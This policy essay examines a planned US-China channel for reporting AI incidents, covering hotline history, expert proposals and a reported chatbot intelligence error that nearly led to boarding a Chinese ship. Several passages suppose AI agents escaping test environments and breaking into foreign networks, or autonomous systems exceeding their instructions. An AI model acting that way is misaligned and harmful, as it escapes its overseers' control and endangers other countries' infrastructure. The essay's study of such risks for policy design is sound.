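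The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notices would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found the same gaps and added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A notice with no agreed meaning could even cause alarm. If Washington reported that an American agent had entered a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the notice was an apology, a cover story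 or a threat.

Bessent has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a government's own models. That covers the clearest case, in which an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese network. Several others are harder:

- A criminal in a third country attacks an American hospital with a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model is Chinese in origin, but Beijing may know nothing about the attack.
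- An agent gets out of its test environment and the developer stops it before it reaches anyone. Nobody abroad has suffered, but the same failure could recur, and foreign developers may use similar safeguards.
- A laboratory's model discovers a serious weakness in widely used cryptography. Nothing has gone wrong, yet a rival would badly want to know.
- A chatbot helps large numbers of people in China evade censorship. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party as well as to international security, so Beijing might report or complain about events that Washington would not consider incidents at all.

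A broad definition would produce many notices about minor matters, which officials might stop reading carefully, while a narrow one would let governments keep quiet about near misses, from which engineers often learn the most. The two countries could start with a short list of undisputed cases, such as an agent inside the other country's power grid or military networks, and add to it as they gained experience. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests a similarly cautious start, with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

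### Who answers, and what happens next?

Bessent and He Lifeng are in charge of economic policy, but a warning about an escaped agent would have to reach people who understand computer networks and, in a bad case, people who command armed forces. In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control formally handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. AsiaOne reports that the United States has no single equivalent and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. Unless the American government names an office to receive warnings, a Chinese notice could reach the government but not the people who need it, as happened with Norway's 1995 warning about its research rocket.

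The two countries also need to agree on what each will do after a warning. The 1971 accidents agreement required the country whose weapon was involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. An AI version could require the sender of the warning to shut the agent down, cancel the passwords it had stolen and give the other side enough technical detail to search its own networks. The receiver could promise to hold off retaliation for a short time while it checked. Both promises would be hard to keep, because a developer may not know where all its agents have gone, and no military will wait long if it thinks an attack is under way.

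A warning has to pass through several hands before it does any good. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company tells its government in time and an 80% chance that the government then decides to pass the news on. Suppose also that the other side has a 50% chance of receiving the message promptly and a 70% chance of believing it. The chance that all four steps succeed is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14

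or 14%. A perfectly reliable line would double that to 28%. If companies also always reported in time, it would rise to 56%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the channel depends on rules inside each country.

### The record of US-China hotlines

The United States and China already have several emergency hotlines, but they have often failed to talk during crises. In 1998 they agreed on a direct link between their presidents. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the American government called a mistake, and Jiang Zemin refused to speak to Bill Clinton for several days. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not answer.

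The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 China suspended several kinds of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had publicly disclosed it. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

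Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has doubts about hotlines because of the balloon episode. In an article that AsiaOne quotes, she blames the Chinese bureaucracy's rigid hierarchy, which discourages junior officers from dealing with Americans on their own initiative. She writes that nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

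Her argument is convincing about telephone calls, because a call needs someone with the authority to speak. But if an American office sends a written notice that an AI agent has escaped, Chinese officials can act on it without replying, or while they wait for instructions. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers use written messages for much the same purpose, as did the original hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter link, not a telephone.

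Freeman's objection is harder to answer when China has the accident. A Chinese official would have to admit a failure to a rival, and an official who can't answer a call without permission is unlikely to volunteer bad news. Democracies can also be slow to admit failures, as India was after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

Kelly and his co-authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, advise building "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Routine traffic built that habit on the nuclear channels. Operators of the Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, and staff at the risk reduction centres handle launch notices. A line reserved for serious AI incidents might sit unused for months, leaving the people on duty to learn how it works during an emergency. Regular drills would help, as would a modest flow of ordinary notices,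 which is one practical argument for later adding some form of prior notice.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Some of the more detailed ideas for such a channel come from outside government. Since 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a private dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, have both taken part. They published proposals in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, and AsiaOne describes the main ideas.

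Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether a government had ordered the attack. In principle, her rule would remove some of that doubt, because an attack would be either deliberate or an accident that the country responsible ought to report, but the victim would still need a reason to believe that country.

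Jiang proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" so they can't use the same term for very different levels of automation.

His other proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about a chain of automatic responses in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Including "still under investigation" is sensible because in the summer of 2026 companies often needed days or weeks to find out what their own agents had done.

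If automated systems can attack each other within seconds, officials will not have time to write to each other over the hotline between attacks. Jiang's hotline could stop an exchange from turning into a war over the following hours, but to stop the exchange itself, the two countries would need something like Sisson's rule, which would require a human to decide before any machine strikes back.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the September agreement includes an incident channel. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could provide the military line that Jiang wants, though the Chinese announcement of the memorandum does not mention AI. R. David Edelman, another participant in the dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast that the dialogue is based on mutual interest rather than trust. He thinks one advantage of such private meetings is that governments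 can take up an idea or disown it.

### The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded

One reported near-crisis shows how AI can bring the two countries close to a clash without any model escaping. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, described it on 18 September. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept, drew attention to it on 28 September but relies on the CNN story, so it is not independent confirmation.

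According to CNN, an intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) traces the claim to an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the military's usual report format, which made the mistake look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

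Officials called off the operation after looking at the underlying evidence, when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The account rests on four anonymous people who knew of the episode, and only two of them described the preparations to board. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The story is detailed and plausible, but it comes from one news organisation. The claim that AI nearly started a war is weaker, because it is one source's opinion. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that search, but it would not necessarily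 have led to war with China.

Prior notice of AI training or tests could not have prevented the mistake, because the analyst was using a finished chatbot for office work. An incident notice could not have prevented it either, because the Americans did not know there had been an incident until they rechecked the intelligence. At that point they needed only to recall their own forces. Asking Beijing about the cargo earlier might have helped, but commanders who believed the report would have feared warning the smugglers, and they had little reason to trust Beijing's answer.

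If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington could have used the channel to tell Beijing within the hour that U.S. forces had acted on a false report and were leaving the ship. Chinese commanders would then have had an explanation other than a deliberate attack on Chinese shipping. It is uncertain whether the new channel covers such a case, since the failure lay partly in a chatbot and partly in the people who trusted it.

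The episode also shows a limit of what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen. Humans were involved at every stage of this military decision. One asked the question, others circulated the answer, and others prepared to board the ship. Somebody prevented the boarding by going back to the original evidence, which a promise of human involvement does not require.
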